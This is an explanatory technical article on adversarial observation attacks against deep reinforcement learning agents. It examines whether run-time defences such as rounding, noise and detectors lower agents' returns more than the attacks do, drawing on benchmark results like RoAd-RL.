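# When defences against observation attacks harm deep reinforcement learning agents more than the attacks do

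## What does it mean for a defence to do more harm than the attack?

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers have trained such networks to play Atari games and Go, control robots and drive. In 2017, they found that small, deliberate changes to a trained network's input can ruin its performance, and they have since proposed many defences. In some experiments, the defence itself reduced the reward more than the attack did, though whether a given experiment shows this depends on which scores one compares.

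### The agent and its loop

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the learner and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the environment is in some true state, and the agent receives an observation of that state. The agent's policy, here a neural network, is the function that turns the observation into an action. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game or a single landing, and the return is the total reward in that episode. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, keeps the true state and the observation separate in its formal model. This distinction matters here because a falsified altitude reading doesn't move a spacecraft, and harms it only through the action the policy then takes.

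An agent's action helps to determine what it observes next, so one mistake can lead to others, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph starts afresh with the next. If a lander fires the wrong engine and tilts, the policy must then act on observations of a tilted craft, a position it may rarely have met in training. Wu and colleagues point out that the effect of an attack on an agent may take several steps to appear. As an invented example, suppose that a disturbance makes the agent choose wrongly in 1 per cent of steps, each independent of the others. Over an episode of 200 steps, the chance of at least one wrong action is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The harm depends on the task. On an empty road the next good action corrects a clumsy one, but a few metres above the ground it may come too late. A wrong action has the same effect whether an attack or a defence caused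 it, so a filter that slightly distorts every observation has as many opportunities to start a chain of errors as an attacker who tampers with every observation.

Three training algorithms recur in the experiments, and they differ in how the finished agent picks an action.

- DQN (deep Q-network), the method of *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), estimates a Q-value for each available action: the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value, except when it explores at random, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out.
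- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a network that outputs a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent draws. The training objective in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) suits continuous actions such as the amount of thrust: one network, the actor, outputs a distribution over possible values, and another, the critic, estimates the return each would bring. Training favours an actor that earns a high return while keeping its choices somewhat random.

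A small change in the observation doesn't affect a DQN agent's action unless it changes which Q-value is largest, in which case the agent switches to a different action. For an agent with continuous actions, almost any change in the observation shifts the action by some amount.

### How an attacker changes an observation

In an observation attack somebody alters what the agent observes and leaves the true state of the environment alone. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest alteration the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm no single number in the observation may move by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm the cap applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker may spend on one number or spread over many. A budget means little without the scale of the observation: 0.05 is a twentieth of the full range for a pixel that runs from 0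 to 1, and may be trifling for a speed in metres per second. (The same letter also denotes the share of random actions in DQN training and the clipping range in PPO. Neither has anything to do with attacks.)

The cheapest of the standard attacks is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy devised for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Applied to an observation o, it gives the altered observation

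õ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒ L(θ, o))

where θ stands for the weights of the network and L for a loss that grows as the output moves away from the right answer. The gradient ∇ₒL gives, for each number in the observation, the direction in which a push raises the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, and every number then moves by the full ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a small change can have a large effect. In a linear function of n inputs whose weights have average size m, the attack changes each input by at most ε but shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with n. A standard Atari agent takes four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. With ε = 0.001 and an m of 0.1, chosen for illustration, the output shifts by about 2.8. For a simulated lander whose observation has eight numbers, the shift is 0.0008. Real networks are only roughly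 linear, so this arithmetic only roughly explains why images are easy to attack.

Attacks on classifiers push the output away from the correct label, but an agent has no such label. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) instead used the action that the policy ranks highest, assuming that the policy performs well. DQN's hard choice of the largest Q-value has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax to compute the attack. Such an attack drives the agent off its preferred action rather than directly minimising the return, so it may not lower the return of an agent whose preferred actions are poor.

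Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes the same kind of step repeatedly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use an iteration of this form:

o⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ o⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₒ L(θ, o⁽ᵏ⁾)) ]

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any result outside the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. Because the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step, PGD can follow the loss where it curves. FGSM is the case of one step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do significantly better. PGD's strength still depends on its settings. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark of attacks and run-time defences, gives PGD ten steps of ε/10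 by default. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a number that starts from its true value then changes by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only a few of a network's inputs. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) score each input using the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input. If raising an input would raise the output the attacker wants and lower the sum of the others, its score is the product of the sizes of those two effects. Otherwise, its score is zero. The attacker alters the top-scoring inputs, recomputes the scores and repeats until the network gives the wanted answer or the attacker reaches the limit on changes. On handwritten digits, this produced the chosen wrong label in 97 per cent of attempts while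 altering about 4 per cent of the pixels on average.

In January 2017, Behzadan and Munir showed in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) that FGSM and JSMA can change the action a DQN prefers in Pong. They attacked the learning process by feeding altered frames to an agent still in training, which then kept losing. A month later, Huang and colleagues gave the first demonstration on fully trained neural policies, attacking agents trained with DQN and two other algorithms in four Atari games. In many cases an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, cut the return by half or more. The attacker did not need the agent's own weights, because perturbations computed on a separately trained network for the same game still lowered the return in most games, though by less.

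A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. Converting the frame to that format erases the change, so rounding the input looks like an obvious remedy.

### Where a defence can sit

Rounding is an example of a run-time defence: a filter or detector placed between the observation and an already trained policy. The attacker's change comes first and the filter second, so the filter processes whatever arrives, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. The common designs are these:

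- Rounding, or feature squeezing, replaces each number with the nearest of a few permitted values, so that small perturbations may vanish.
- Added noise perturbs the observation at random, to blur a carefully aimed change.
- Averaging passes on the mean or the median of the last few observations, which damps any change that lasts only one step.
- Outlier clipping pulls back numbers that lie far from their recent typical values.
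- Detection flags suspicious observations and substitutes an earlier one that raised no alarm.

A training-time defence changes how the policy learns. In adversarial training, the agent trains on attacked observations. Mądry and colleagues formulate this approach for classifiers as choosing the weights that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation the budget allows. A smoothness penalty favours policies whose output hardly changes when the observation changes slightly. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) traces this idea to a proof that such consistency limits how much an attack can reduce the return.

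How to measure the harm a defence does depends on where the defence is applied. An operator can switch off a filter and test the same network without it. A training-time defence changes the network's weights, so the comparison is between two separately trained networks. Huang and colleagues note that policies trained for the same task can differ considerably through random initialisation alone, so a fair test needs several training runs with the defence and several without it.

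### Four returns

Either way, the comparison needs the agent's average return in four conditions.

| | Nobody attacks | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | C₀ | A₀ |
| Defence in place | C₁ | A₁ |

Three differences between them do most of the work:

- attack damage = C₀ − A₀
- defence cost = C₀ − C₁
- defence benefit = A₁ − A₀

Suppose a lander earns 200 points when undisturbed and 150 under attack. With a filter, it earns 190 when undisturbed and 175 under attack. The attack alone lowers the score by 50 points. The filter lowers it by 10 when there is no attack and raises it by 25 when there is one, recovering half of the loss. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how often attacks occur.

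Differences are safer than percentages here because return can be negative or close to zero in tasks that penalise failure. Any report of A₁ should also describe the attack used to measure it. Mohan and colleagues compute their perturbations from the policy alone and then pass the result through the filter. An adaptive attack, computed with knowledge of the defence, may lower A₁ and shrink the benefit without changing C₀, A₀ or C₁.

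A small negative benefit measured over a handful of episodes is also weak evidence of harm, because it could be due to chance. Suppose that the scores of single episodes have a standard deviation of 100 points, again an invented figure. An average over ten episodes, the number that Huang and colleagues used for each result, then has a standard error of about 32 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 45. That is nearly as large as the attack's entire damage in the example. With 120 episodes in each condition, the standard error of the difference falls to about 13.

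### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that a defence does more harm than the attack has two possible meanings:

- **Claim (a):** under attack, the defended agent does worse than the undefended one. In symbols, A₁ < A₀, so the defence benefit is negative.
- **Claim (b):** with no attack at all, the defence costs more than the attack would have. In symbols, C₁ < A₀, so the defence cost exceeds the attack damage.

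Claim (b) is the more serious criticism because it would mean that an undefended agent attacked in every episode scores higher than a defended agent that is never attacked. Without a defence, each hypothetical agent below scores 200 points when it isn't attacked and 150 when it is.

| Defence | C₁ | A₁ | Defence cost | Defence benefit | Claim (a) | Claim (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that pays | 190 | 175 | 10 | 25 | no | no |
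| Filter that fails under attack | 180 | 120 | 20 | −30 | yes | no |
| Filter that the attack offsets | 140 | 155 | 60 | 5 | no | yes |
| Filter that ruins everything | 60 | 55 | 140 | −95 | yes | yes |

Claim (a) could be true without claim (b). A detector might rarely trigger in ordinary episodes, and so do little harm there, but respond to an attack by giving the policy one outdated observation after another.

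It is stranger for claim (b) to hold without claim (a), because the attack then has to raise the defended agent's return, as it does in the table, from 140 to 155. If C₁ is lower than A₀ and A₁ is not, then A₁ must be larger than C₁. Claim (b) therefore implies claim (a) whenever the attack lowers the defended agent's return or leaves it unchanged. An attack can still raise the return, since an attacker who ignores the filter may happen to counteract the filter's own distortion of the observation. Mohan and colleagues even measured higher returns with an attack than without one for an undefended PPO agent, which they attributed to how poorly that agent had learned its task.

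Whether both claims are true also depends on the attack and its budget. For example, a defence might hold the return at 140 whatever the attacker does, while an undefended agent earns 190 under a weak attack and 60 under a strong one. Both claims are then true for the weak attack and false for the strong one. An average over several budgets can support or contradict the claims, depending on how many small budgets the experimenter included.

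A study that reports A₀ and A₁ without C₁ can settle claim (a) but usually not claim (b). The reverse gap also occurs. For a simulated drone task, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports a clean return of 553 for agents hardened in training and 1137 for undefended ones. The defence therefore lowers clean return by 584 points, slightly more than half. But the study measures its attacks on the hardened agents by safety cost, a penalty for unsafe behaviour that is counted separately from return. Because the two measures have different units, they can't be subtracted, and the 584-point drop does not by itself establish either claim.

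## In which experiments did a run-time defence cost more than the attack?

In June 2026, Mohan and colleagues reported that some common defences in their RoAd-RL benchmark do more damage than the attacks they are meant to stop. In most of the informative conditions, the published scores support claim (a), that the defended agent does worse under attack. They only suggest claim (b), because the paper omits the scores needed to settle it. The clearest measurement of claim (b) comes from a 2024 experiment on Atari games, where the claim held at some attack strengths but not others.

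### How RoAd-RL tests a defence

Mohan and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents on two tasks, for six agents in total. In LunarLander, the agent steers a small craft down to a landing pad and observes eight numbers, such as its height, speed and tilt. In Highway, it drives among other cars and observes 25 numbers describing the vehicles' positions and motion. The SAC agents were trained on continuous versions of both tasks.

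Each agent faced FGSM, PGD and JSMA attacks with budgets (ε) of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. The budget limits the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation for agents with discrete actions and the ℓ2 norm for agents with continuous actions, so the same ε allows smaller perturbations against SAC. On Highway, the ℓ∞ limit lets an attack change all 25 numbers in the observation by ε, which produces a perturbation five times as large as the ℓ2 limit allows.

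Each agent faced the attacks with one of seven defences in place, or with none.

| Defence | Setting |
|---|---|
| Averaging ("temporal smoothing") | Mean of the last 3 observations |
| Median | Median of each number over the last 5 observations |
| Noise | Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.01 |
| Rounding ("feature squeezing") | 4 bits per number, or 16 permitted values |
| Outlier clipping | Limit of 4 median absolute deviations from typical values |
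| Detector | Alarm based on the statistics of recent observations |
| Normalise and clip | Range from −1 to 1 |

Each combination of agent, attack and defence ran for 600 episodes, with 40 at each budget for each of three random seeds. The seeds vary only the episodes, not the training, so each agent is a single trained network. A fixed formula derives each episode's seed from the experiment's seed and the episode's number, so every defence should be tested from the same starting conditions.

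The paper condenses those 600 episodes into one score, the normalised AUC-ε. This is the area under the curve of average return against ε, divided by the area for the same agent with neither attack nor defence. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it does undisturbed. Mohan and colleagues don't say how they compute the area. If they join the five points with straight lines, which is the usual method, the return at ε = 0 makes up 5 per cent of the score and the returns at the two largest budgets make up 65 per cent.

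The ratio can be negative because LunarLander deducts points for crashing and for firing the engines, so an agent that keeps crashing can end with a negative return. The divisor, the undisturbed agent's return, stays positive as long as that agent lands well. The DQN lander's best average over 200 training episodes was 273 points. If its undisturbed return in the benchmark was about the same, a score of −2.018 means an average of about −550 points.

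A negative score shows only that the defended agent's return averaged less than zero over the five budgets. It doesn't establish the interpretation in the paper's caption, that the defence alone does more harm than any attack. In a task without negative returns, even a ruinous defence would score above zero.

### The scores

These are the printed scores for the DQN and SAC agents.

| Agent and attack | None | Noise | Rounding | Averaging | Median | Clipping | Detector |
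|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.728 | 0.547 | 0.805 | 0.794 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander DQN, PGD | 0.848 | 0.804 | 0.429 | 0.871 | 0.847 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander DQN, JSMA | 0.920 | 0.813 | 0.431 | 0.885 | 0.886 | −0.499 | −2.027 |
| LunarLander SAC, FGSM | 0.967 | 0.827 | 0.387 | 0.970 | 0.968 | −0.862 | −0.633 |
| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.556 | 0.346 | 0.752 | 0.656 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
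| LunarLander SAC, JSMA | 0.802 | 0.663 | 0.285 | 0.837 | 0.819 | −0.851 | −0.737 |
| Highway DQN, FGSM | 0.969 | 0.965 | 0.933 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Highway DQN, PGD | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.911 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Highway DQN, JSMA | 1.001 | 0.998 | 0.938 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| Highway SAC, FGSM | 1.002 | 1.001 | 0.987 | 0.541 | 0.530 | 0.318 | 0.153 |
| Highway SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 1.003 | 0.979 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 0.302 | 0.170 |
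| Highway SAC, JSMA | 1.003 | 1.002 | 0.982 | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.314 | 0.166 |

FGSM lowers the undefended DQN lander's score by about a fifth. With rounding, the loss grows to 45 per cent, and with outlier clipping or the detector it is far larger. If the undisturbed return is taken as 273, the attack lowers it by about 57 points with no defence and by about 825 with the detector running.

The attacks have no measurable effect on SAC on Highway, but averaging the last three observations nearly halves its score, and the detector cuts the score by more than four-fifths. The same detector lowers the DQN driver's score by about 2 per cent. A defence that badly harms one agent can therefore be almost harmless to another, even on a similar road. The reasons differ between filters, and the next three sections discuss them.

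The table above omits the two PPO agents because their scores carry little information. On Highway, PPO scores exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every defence. Mohan and colleagues do not explain why. The cause could be a policy that takes the same actions whatever it observes, or a fault in the test.

The LunarLander scores are hard to interpret because each is divided by the agent's undisturbed return, which may have been small. Mohan and colleagues mark this PPO agent as close to a random baseline. Its undefended scores under attack run from 1.282 to 1.471, and with outlier clipping they fall to between −16.4 and −16.7. The divisor was probably much smaller than 122.5 points, the agent's best average in training, because with that divisor a score of −16.6 would mean a return of about −2,030, almost four times as bad as anything in the DQN rows. If the undisturbed return were 20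 points, a shift of 10 points would move the score by 0.5. Rounding and noise both raise this agent's score under all three attacks, though neither does so for any agent in the table above.

### How often the defence made matters worse

The twelve rows above contain 72 scores with a defence in place, and 60 of them are lower than the score with no defence under the same attack. Mohan and colleagues don't give this count. Including the unreliable LunarLander PPO agent would make it 70 of 90.

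| Defence | Better than none | Worse than none | Mean change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 6 | 6 | −0.10 | 0.162 | 0.474 |
| Median | 4 | 8 | −0.11 | 0.066 | 0.472 |
| Noise | 0 | 12 | −0.05 | none | 0.140 |
| Rounding | 0 | 12 | −0.23 | none | 0.580 |
| Outlier clipping | 1 | 11 | −0.91 | 0.014 | 1.829 |
| Detector | 1 | 11 | −1.29 | 0.010 | 2.947 |

Twelve of the 60 losses and five of the twelve gains are trivial, at 0.01 or less. Of the changes larger than 0.1, 33 are losses and one is a gain. The 72 scores are far from independent, because they come from only four trained networks and a filter that hurts a network under FGSM will usually hurt it under PGD too.

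Averaging produces the only large gain. PGD cuts the SAC lander's score to 0.590, the lowest undefended score in the benchmark, and averaging raises it to 0.752. Mohan and colleagues describe this as a relative recovery of about 27 per cent, measured against the attacked score. Averaging restores about 40 per cent of the score lost to the attack.

The Highway SAC scores contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that temporal smoothing (averaging) "consistently achieves strong performance". Averaging scores 0.541, 0.530 and 0.547 there, compared with about 1.00 for no defence. Those three losses make its mean change negative; without them it would be about +0.02. The scores do support the narrower claim in the body of the paper, that averaging is the most reliable defence on LunarLander, where it scores higher than no defence in five of six rows. Judged by mean change, noise appears to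 be the mildest of the six defences, but it never improves a score.

None of these scores has an error bar. As a rough guide, suppose that single LunarLander episodes have a standard deviation of 100 points, the illustrative figure used earlier. The difference between two scores for the DQN lander then has a standard error of about 0.025. On that assumption, chance could easily explain averaging's gains of 0.012 and 0.023 for this agent. It could not plausibly explain the SAC lander's gain of 0.162, let alone the losses from rounding, clipping and the detector. The standard error would be smaller if the runs shared starting conditions and larger if the agent's scores varied more. A larger uncertainty would remain in either case, because a second network trained in the same way might respond differently to the same filter.

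### The scores that would settle claim (b)

Claim (b) compares the defended agent's return without an attack, C₁, with the undefended agent's return under attack, A₀. Mohan and colleagues must have measured C₁, because their sweep includes ε = 0 and their attack conditions include a clean one. They report running all 192 combinations of four attack conditions, eight defence conditions and six agents, but they give results for 126. They leave out all the clean runs, with or without a defence, and all the runs with normalise-and-clip.

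The printed scores can't show whether claim (b) is true, because ε = 0 contributes so little to each of them. On Highway, SAC with the detector scores about 0.16, which is consistent with two cases. If the detector does no harm when nobody attacks, claim (b) is false, and the weights given above imply an average score of about 0.12 at the other four budgets. Claim (b) is true if the detector does equal harm at every budget, including zero, with a score of about 0.16 at each.

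Still, the pattern across attacks favours claim (b). The undefended DQN lander scores 0.793, 0.848 and 0.920 under the three attacks, so they differ in how much damage they do. With the detector in place, it scores −2.018, −2.019 and −2.027. If the attacks were causing this damage, we would expect the weaker ones to do less of it. The simplest explanation is that the detector makes the lander fail whatever the attacker does, and would probably do so with no attacker at all. The scores don't prove this, because a detector that does nothing in ordinary flight but reacts in the same way to even the smallest perturbation would also produce them.

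The inference is stronger for averaging on Highway. Without a defence, the attacks leave SAC's return unchanged. Averaging has no alarm that an attack could set off, and it processes clean and altered observations the same way. The loss of nearly half the score therefore very likely comes from the averaging itself. Since A₀ on Highway is about equal to the undisturbed return, any real loss of return in clean episodes makes claim (b) true there.

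Mohan and colleagues, who have the unpublished returns at ε = 0, conclude that some defences "can significantly degrade nominal performance", meaning performance without an attack. Publishing those returns would show which defences lower performance, and by how much.

The implementation is least certain for the two defences with the worst scores, the detector and outlier clipping. In the documentation for version 0.0.2 of the RoAd-RL software, Mohan and colleagues list seven defences, but in place of the detector is a filter based on principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the main directions in which observations vary. The documentation also describes outlier clipping in terms of standard deviations, whereas the paper uses median absolute deviations. Anyone repeating the test would therefore need to check which filters they are running.

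### Experiments that measured the clean cost

*Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) reports the comparison that RoAd-RL leaves out. It tests randomised smoothing, a run-time defence in which the network evaluates many copies of the observation, each with fresh random noise, and the agent acts on the combined result. The tests cover four kinds of DQN agent in the Atari games Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. One kind had ordinary training. The others, SA-DQN, RadialDQN and WocaR-DQN, had training meant to make them withstand attacks, so smoothing gives them a second layer of defence.

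The table gives rewards normalised and averaged over the three games. The attack is PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget.

| Agent | Clean, no smoothing | Clean, with smoothing | Attacked, no smoothing: ε = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 1.000 | 0.424 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SA-DQN | 0.949 | 0.345 | 0.825 | 0.302 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.185 |
| RadialDQN | 0.926 | 0.310 | 0.947 | 0.770 | 0.337 | 0.206 | 0.210 |
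| WocaR-DQN | 0.865 | 0.253 | 0.617 | 0.218 | 0.204 | 0.208 | 0.216 |

Claim (b) is true wherever an attacked score without smoothing exceeds the clean score with smoothing in the same row. For RadialDQN, this happens at budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. At 0.01, smoothing alone lowers the agent's score to 0.310, while the attack alone leaves it at 0.947, slightly above its clean score. By 0.04, the attack does more harm than smoothing. For SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN, this change happens between 0.01 and 0.02. For plain DQN, claim (b) is false at every budget because the attack reduces the score to zero even at the smallest one. Smoothing removes more than half of this agent's reward without improving its attacked score, which stays at 0.000.

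Sun and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents with a stronger version of PGD, designed for use against smoothing. The attacked scores with and without smoothing are therefore not directly comparable, which weakens them as evidence for claim (a). Claim (b) doesn't depend on that comparison. Where claim (b) holds, claim (a) also holds unless ordinary PGD would have raised the smoothed agent's score. For RadialDQN at 0.01, ordinary PGD would have had to triple that score for claim (a) to fail.

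The same defence lowers scores much less on two simulated walking tasks where Sun and colleagues tested PPO agents. Smoothing lowers plain PPO's score without an attack from 0.870 to 0.783, while the mildest of four attacks lowers it to 0.595 without smoothing. Smoothing therefore does less harm than the attack, and claim (b) is false. For some agents with protective training, the two scores are nearly equal. One scores 0.740 with smoothing and no attack, and 0.760 with the mildest attack and no smoothing, a difference too small to show which does more harm.

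Results were also mixed in a recent experiment with several robots. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid without blocking one another. Each robot observed a 5-by-5 window around itself, and all four shared one network. Without an attack, 95.8 per cent of the robots reached their goals, but randomised smoothing at run time reduced this to about 65 per cent.

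Across 21 kinds of disturbance, the unsmoothed robots succeed in 73.3 per cent of cases on average and 2.5 per cent in the worst case. Claim (b) is therefore true on average but false in the worst case. However, the average understates the effect of attacks, because 11 of the 21 disturbances are random noise or missing data rather than deliberate attacks on the network. Ahmed recommends running the network without smoothing but gives no success rate for the smoothed robots under attack, so claim (a) remains open.

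### Experiments in which filters paid

A year before RoAd-RL, members of the same group published encouraging results in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025). They attacked a DQN driver with FGSM in two road scenarios and filtered its observations in three ways: with random noise, with PCA, and with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean observations and so remove whatever doesn't belong in them. They also tried an ensemble, which feeds the policy the average of the three filtered observations.

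| Condition | Highway: return | Highway: collision rate | Merge: return | Merge: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, no defence | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| FGSM, noise | 6.57 | 0.25 | 7.85 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, autoencoder | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, PCA | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, ensemble | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

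Every filter raises the average return under attack, so claim (a) is false throughout. On Highway, the gains from single filters are small, between one and two standard errors given the printed standard deviations and 100 episodes per condition. The fall in collisions is more convincing, and in the merging scenario the gains in return are far too large to be chance. The ensemble performs strikingly better than the single filters, but the proposed explanation, that the filters compensate for one another's failures, remains a hypothesis. The study didn't test the filters without an attack, so it can't establish how much they harm an agent that isn't under attack, and claim (b) remains undecided.

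This seems to contradict RoAd-RL, where noise never helped the DQN driver on Highway. The difference is at least partly due to how much damage the attacks did. FGSM removed four-fifths of the driver's return in the 2025 experiment, but only about 3 per cent of the score in RoAd-RL. A filter that restored every observation exactly could have recovered only that 3 per cent, and an imperfect filter can easily lose as much. When an attack does almost no damage, testing defences against it mostly measures their side effects. A later section discusses whether stronger attacks would have changed the RoAd-RL results.

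Attacks tend to do much more damage in tests on Atari games. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that blurred images make a DQN agent lose every point in Pong, for a score of −21. Under the same attack, the agent averages 20 with DMBP, a defence based on a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy data back into clean data. In Freeway, the score under this attack is 18 without the defence and 33.2 with it. Claim (b) can't be true of the Pong result, however many points the agent loses by using DMBP in a clean game, because −21 is the lowest possible score in Pong.

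*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that median filtering and a diffusion-based filter both protected agents better than adversarial training did, although the attack still lowered the agents' performance.

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues, 2021) reports all four returns for a run-time defence called Visual Foresight, and by its figures the defence reduced returns only slightly. The study tested it on DQN agents in Pong and Freeway. Visual Foresight predicts the current frame from the last three frames and the actions taken, then compares the Q-values for the predicted and actual inputs. If they differ too much, the agent acts on the prediction. RoAd-RL's detector instead substitutes a past observation.

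| Game, with FGSM at ε = 0.01 | C₀ | A₀ | C₁ | A₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 32.6 |

In Pong the defence costs nothing and recovers everything. In Freeway it costs 2 points in a clean game and returns 32.6 under attack.

The defence did less well against universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker computes in advance and adds to every frame. At a budget of 0.01, one such attack kept the Pong agent's score at −21.0 with or without Visual Foresight. Across two games, five attacks and three budgets, though, the defended agent scored higher than the undefended one in 26 of 30 conditions and the same in three. In the remaining condition, Freeway at the largest budget, the defended agent scored 1.0 and the undefended one 1.2, each over only ten episodes. Claim (b) is false in all 30 conditions, because the attacks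 alone left scores so low that a defence could hardly reduce them further.

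## Why can rounding observations or adding noise to them hurt the agent?

In RoAd-RL, rounding observations or adding noise to them lowered every informative score. The harm depends on how much the filter changes observations compared with the attack, and on whether the policy was trained on observations altered this way.

### From photographs to eight numbers

Rounding came to reinforcement learning from image classification, where it was called feature squeezing. Xu, Evans and Qi argued in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) that the space of possible inputs is often larger than a classifier needs, which gives attackers more ways to fool it. Cutting each pixel from 8 bits to 4 leaves 16 levels of brightness instead of 256, so many slightly different images become identical. Xu and colleagues report that this kind of squeezing kept accuracy on ordinary images.

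They used it mainly to detect attacks. The network classifies both the original and the squeezed image, and the system rejects the input if the two answers differ too much. Against attackers who didn't know about the defence, a combination of squeezers caught 98 per cent of altered handwritten digits and 85 per cent of altered photographs, with false alarms on about 5 per cent of inputs. RoAd-RL's version makes no such comparison. Its policy acts only on the rounded observation, so any rounding error can directly affect the choice of action.

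The linear arithmetic from the first section shows why an image can tolerate these errors while a lander's observation may not. An aimed attack on n inputs with weights of size m shifts the output by ε·m·n. Rounding errors are not aimed, so they largely cancel if they are independent. Their typical combined effect is (Δ/√12)·m·√n, where Δ is the gap between neighbouring permitted values and Δ/√12 is the standard deviation of an error spread evenly over one gap.

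| Observation | n | Δ with 4 bits | Shift from an attack, ε = 0.01 | Typical shift from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari frames, pixels from 0 to 1 | 28,224 | 0.067 | 282m | 3.2m |
| Lander, each number from −1 to 1 | 8 | 0.133 | 0.08m | 0.11m |

On the Atari frames, rounding disturbs the output about a ninetieth as much as the attack. On the lander, it disturbs the output more than the attack. These figures are rough, since real networks aren't linear and neighbouring pixels often share the same rounding error. But they are consistent with Mohan and colleagues' explanation for their LunarLander results, that rounding can distort a compact observation more severely than the attack. The method may therefore suit images better.

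### How large is the rounding error?

With B bits, each number can take 2ᴮ permitted values. If these are evenly spaced from one end of a range of width R to the other, they leave 2ᴮ − 1 gaps, each of width Δ = R/(2ᴮ − 1). A number halfway between two permitted values moves furthest, by half a gap:

largest rounding error = R / (2(2ᴮ − 1))

RoAd-RL uses 4 bits, which makes the largest rounding error R/30. That is 0.067 for a range of width 2 and 0.33 for a range of width 10, whereas the strongest attack moves a number by at most 0.05. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of rounding relative to the attack, because FGSM moves nearly every number by its full budget, while rounding rarely produces its largest error. The typical rounding error, Δ/√12, is 0.038 for a width of 2, which is larger than the attack at three of the four non-zero budgets. For a width of 10 it is 0.19, which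 is larger than the attack at all four.

Neither the paper nor the software documentation by Mohan and colleagues states the range. The code for version 2 of LunarLander, *lunar_lander.py*, declares these bounds for the six numbers that describe the craft's motion:

| Quantity | Declared bounds | Largest error with 4 bits | Permitted values between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical position | ±1.5 | 0.10 | 10 |
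| Horizontal and vertical velocity | ±5 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Angle, in radians | ±π | 0.21 | 4 |
| Angular velocity | ±5 | 0.33 | 4 |

The other two numbers show whether each leg touches the ground. They are always 0 or 1, so rounding over that range does not change them.

A comment in the code gives the useful range as −1 to 1, with occasional spikes beyond it. If RoAd-RL rounds over the declared bounds, a velocity in the useful range can take only four values: −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. The nominally 4-bit filter would then keep only about 2 bits of the velocity, and the angle could be off by up to 12 degrees of tilt.

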